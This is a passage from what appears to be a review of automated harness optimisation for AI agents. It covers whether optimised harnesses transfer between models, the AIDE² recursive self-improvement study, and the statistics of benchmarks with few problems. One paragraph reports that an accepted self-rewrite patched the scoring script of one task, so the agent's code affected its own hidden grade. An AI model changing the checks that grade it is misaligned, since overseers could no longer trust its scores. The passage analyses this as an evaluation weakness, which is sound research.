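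Xu then tested the first GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five benchmarks that had not been used to develop it. It beat the seed by about 12.5 points on average, but most of the increase came from BrowseComp-Plus. Scores on the other four benchmarks stayed close to the seed's, so the gain on BrowseComp-Plus must have been around 60 points. Unlike the seed, the harness could shorten long tool outputs and old conversation. That may explain the jump on BrowseComp-Plus, a search task in which the agent reads many long documents, though Xu did not isolate the cause.

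The weaker models gained less from the same procedure. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points on new tasks from the five original benchmarks, and the harness that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for itself scored below the seed.

### Another target model

Developers replace the model inside an agent every few months, so a harness that works with only one model soon becomes obsolete. Testing a harness with other models takes little compute because it requires no new search. Zhang and colleagues ran the HarnessCompass harness, developed with GPT-5.4, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 450 new tasks, Sonnet scored 70.2% with the seed harness and 73.6% with the HarnessCompass harness, a gain of 3.4 points compared with 8.8 for GPT-5.4. The stronger model had less room to improve, and some edits may have suited only GPT-5.4.

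Ursekar and colleagues made the same test in the VeRO study, with more models. They took the best harnesses that two optimisers had developed for GPT-4.1 mini and tried them with other target models. Of 22 combinations, 12 improved on the seed, 9 got worse and 1 did not change. Several of the failures say little about transfer, since they came from harnesses by GPT-5.2-Codex that had hardly improved on the seed with GPT-4.1 mini either. The harnesses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had real gains to transfer. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points:

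| Task | GPT-4.1 mini (original, best run) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | +13 | +7 | – | −6 | +5 | +8 |
| **GPQA** | +5 | +2 | −5 | – | +4 | −7 |
| **SimpleQA** | +11 | +2 | – | 0 | – | – |
| **Retail help desk** | +34 | +24 | +22 | – | – | – |

All four harnesses improved GPT-4.1, which comes from the same family as the original model, but by less than they had improved GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the drop is selection bias, because the original figures are the best of three runs. With models from other families, scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Most of these differences are too small to interpret on sets of 80 to 115 cases, where the standard error of a difference is often 5 to 7 points. The exception is the help-desk harness, which gained more than 20 points with two new models. This is the study's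 best evidence that a finished harness can remain useful when its model is replaced.

Huang and colleagues also changed the target model in Evo-Bench, and concluded that the improved harnesses transfer between models. Their experiment did not test this, because the optimisers started again from the seed with each target model. To test transfer, they would have had to run the harness developed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash unedited with the other two models. Their results do support the claim that the optimisers can improve harnesses for different target models, since the overall score rose with all three. GLM-5.2 also did better than Qwen3.7-Max as an optimiser each time, by 1.3, 2.0 and 5.7 points, but there was only one run per combination, so the smaller margins could be chance.

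### An optimiser improved on some problems and tested on others

Testing an optimiser on new optimisation problems takes a lot of compute, because every result requires a complete search. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale than most in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, with a target agent that is itself an optimiser. They work at Weco AI, which develops both AIDE, the agent they tested, and the human-built version they compared it with.

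AIDE improves a piece of code against a measurable score by drafting versions, repairing them and refining the best. In Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE², a second agent rewrites AIDE's own code. Each rewritten AIDE then works through a fixed set of tasks on a fixed budget. The tasks involve training models, writing heuristics for hard combinatorial puzzles and improving harnesses. AIDE sees a public score while it works on a task, but its grade is the average private score of the solutions it returns for all the tasks. It never sees the private scores.

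The system accepts a rewrite only if its grade is higher than the current version's. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE, which people built over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The private scores keep AIDE from fitting its solutions to the grade, but AIDE² still uses the grade to choose among 99 candidates, so the 0.778 is a validation score with the usual selection bias. The team had also removed the parts specific to machine learning from the starting version of AIDE, which left easy improvements to make. One of the accepted changes was to the evaluation itself. The scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting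 it. But the patch shows that the agent's code could affect its own hidden scoring, which HarnessOpt-Bench's isolation is designed to prevent. The repair may account for part of the rise in the grade.

The tests on outside benchmarks are better evidence. The team compared the starting agent, the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent.

| Outside benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Runs per task | Best improved version |
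|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALE-Bench** | Optimisation puzzles from programming contests | 10 | 10 | Step 85 |
| **MLE-bench** | Kaggle contests | 22 | 3 | Step 47 |
| **FML-Bench** | Research codebases in machine learning | 18 | 3 | Step 85 |
| **WeatherBench 2** | The core of a weather-forecasting model | 1 | 3 | Step 47 |

Both improved versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and the final version matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. But on MLE-bench and WeatherBench 2, the final version did worse than the version from step 47, although its grade was higher. Srikanth and colleagues expect some of this because the grade averages over different kinds of work. Later rewrites may also have received higher grades partly by luck.

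Weather forecasting is the only field in the table that is unlike anything in the selection tasks. Both improved versions found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all three runs, while the starting and human-built agents came close in at most one run each. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task. The final version also gives its language model a short summary instead of the full history, which should help almost anywhere. This made prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks, so a fixed budget allowed more steps.

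The team also checked a behaviour that the grade did not measure. They had the agents write fast GPU programs and counted how often a program that did well in an isolated speed test failed to speed up real model training. This happened in 55% of 38 test combinations for the starting agent, 39% for the version from step 47, 32% for the final version and 39% for the human-built agent. The final version failed in only three fewer combinations than the human-built agent.

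For self-improvement to accelerate, an improved AIDE would also have to be better at rewriting AIDE. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having the step-47 version do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent do it in another three. All six runs started from the same agent, and the two groups' final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782. The team calls the result inconclusive and says that enough runs to settle it would cost too much.

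### Four problems are a sample of four

HarnessOpt-Bench has 267 test cases but only four optimisation problems, so a claim that one optimiser is generally better than another rests on a sample of four problems. Evo-Bench has 448 test cases, but its main experiment uses only one optimisation problem.

Suppose the advantage of one optimiser over another varies between problems with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{prob}}$, and that the benchmark measures it on each problem with an error of $\sigma_{\text{meas}}$. The average advantage over $T$ problems has a variance of

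$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prob}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{meas}}^2}{T}$$

More test cases and repeated runs reduce only the measurement error, $\sigma_{\text{meas}}$. If an optimiser is good at document questions but poor at command-line work, testing it on more document questions will not reveal the weakness.

In the published HarnessOpt-Bench results for the shared coding tool, Claude Opus 5's gains beat Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.12, 0.33, 0.14 and 0.22 on the four tasks, an average of 0.20. With only four values, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.2 standard errors either side of the average, from about 0.05 to 0.35. Opus 5 is probably the better optimiser on problems like these, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by an average of 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15, so either could be better on a fifth problem.

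If two optimisers were equally good, one or the other would still win all four problems one time in eight. A benchmark needs at least six problems for the chance of a win on every problem to fall below 5%.

These calculations treat the problems as a random sample of those that people might care about, which is an optimistic assumption. Three of HarnessOpt-Bench's four problems involve answering questions, so they may resemble one another more than a random sample would. Other studies suggest that results can vary widely between problems. HarnessCompass gained 8.8 points on new SWE-bench Verified tasks in its developers' experiment, but finished 3.9 points below the seed when Zhu and colleagues tested it on new OfficeQA questions. Meta-Harness gained an average of 6.9 points across the six benchmarks in Hong and colleagues' study, but finished 4.4 points below the seed on the same OfficeQA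 questions. The OfficeQA test has only 76 questions, so noise may explain part of the reversal.

For a fixed number of test cases, spreading them over more problems always gives a more precise comparison, because $\sigma_{\text{prob}}^2$ is divided by a larger $T$. But every optimiser has to run a new search for each extra problem, and on OfficeQA a full search uses about twice as many attempts as the final test. AIDE² was tested on 51 outside tasks partly because each was a coding problem with a small budget. Harness optimisation takes more compute, because the optimiser has to run a whole agent many times to learn whether one edit helped.
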